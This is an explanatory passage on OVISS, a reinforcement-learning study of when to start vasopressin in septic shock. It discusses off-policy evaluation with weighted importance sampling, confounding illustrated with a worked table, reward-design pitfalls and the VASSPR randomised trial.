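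The researchers trained their model on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. For each hour after the onset of shock, the model decided whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with short-term changes in measures such as blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. Like an offline DQN, the model learned a new policy from other people's decisions. However, the methods section describes the learning in general terms and leaves the details to a supplement, so the study isn't specifically a test of Q-learning.

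They then compared the learned rule with the decisions doctors had made for 10,217 patients in other hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock onset | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. This is an association, although the headline of a CHEST Physician news report, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents it as an effect. In the same report, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

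### Why a rule nobody has followed is hard to evaluate

Estimating how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. OVISS used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new rule would have done:

```
weight of a patient = product over all hours of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

estimated reward = Σ (weight × observed reward) / Σ weight
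```

Here π is the new rule and μ is the doctors' behaviour. If the rule always recommends one action, any patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the 10,217 patients, while doctors did so in 3,186. At least 5,698 patients, or 56%, never received vasopressin when the rule would have given it. A strict version of the rule would give all of them a weight of zero, along with anyone who received the drug at a different hour. Fewer patients therefore remain to evaluate a new policy as it differs more from current practice.

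Some other estimators avoid multiplying so many ratios by estimating how often each policy visits each state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) tested methods of this kind on Atari in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*. The existing method was unstable and often had errors of many orders of magnitude. Estimating the policy's action values with ordinary bootstrapping worked better. The researchers could measure these errors because they could run the policy in the game, which a hospital can't safely do with an untested treatment rule.

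Even with plenty of matching patients, the records may leave out something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose vasopressin timing has no effect at all, and that 20% of patients with a mild infection die and 60% of those with a severe one, but the records don't show which is which. If doctors happen to follow the rule for 80 of 100 mild cases and 40 of 100 severe ones, the results look like this:

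| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the rule | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| Differed from the rule | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The rule appears to save lives, although following it makes no difference to anyone.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about OVISS in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians. The data left out antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with the treatment and the outcome by about 46% each. They also note that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs found at most a small effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a confidence interval that includes 1, meaning no effect.

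The reward may also be a problem. Murray and colleagues give the penalty for a death as 20 points and the reward for lowering the norepinephrine dose as 1 point. Without discounting, 21 such reductions would outweigh a death. OVISS tested equal weights for the different parts of the reward, but this made mortality count for even less. Murray and colleagues suggest a reward whose short-term parts can never add up to more than the penalty for a death.

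Learning from records avoids exploration during training, but the policy doesn't get its first real test until someone uses it. OVISS hasn't reached that stage, and Murray and colleagues stress that off-policy evaluation can't replace a prospective study of safety and effectiveness.

A randomised trial can answer part of the medical question. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe one, VASSPR, in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic … Trial*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until the dose reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from the assigned threshold for individual patients, and an independent board monitored safety. Alternating between thresholds is also a form of exploration, but both options fall within normal medical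 practice.

Enrolment was due to close in July 2025, and the 2026 review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still describes the best time to start vasopressin as uncertain. The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so even a clear result in favour of the lower one would not validate the OVISS rule, which also uses many other measurements.
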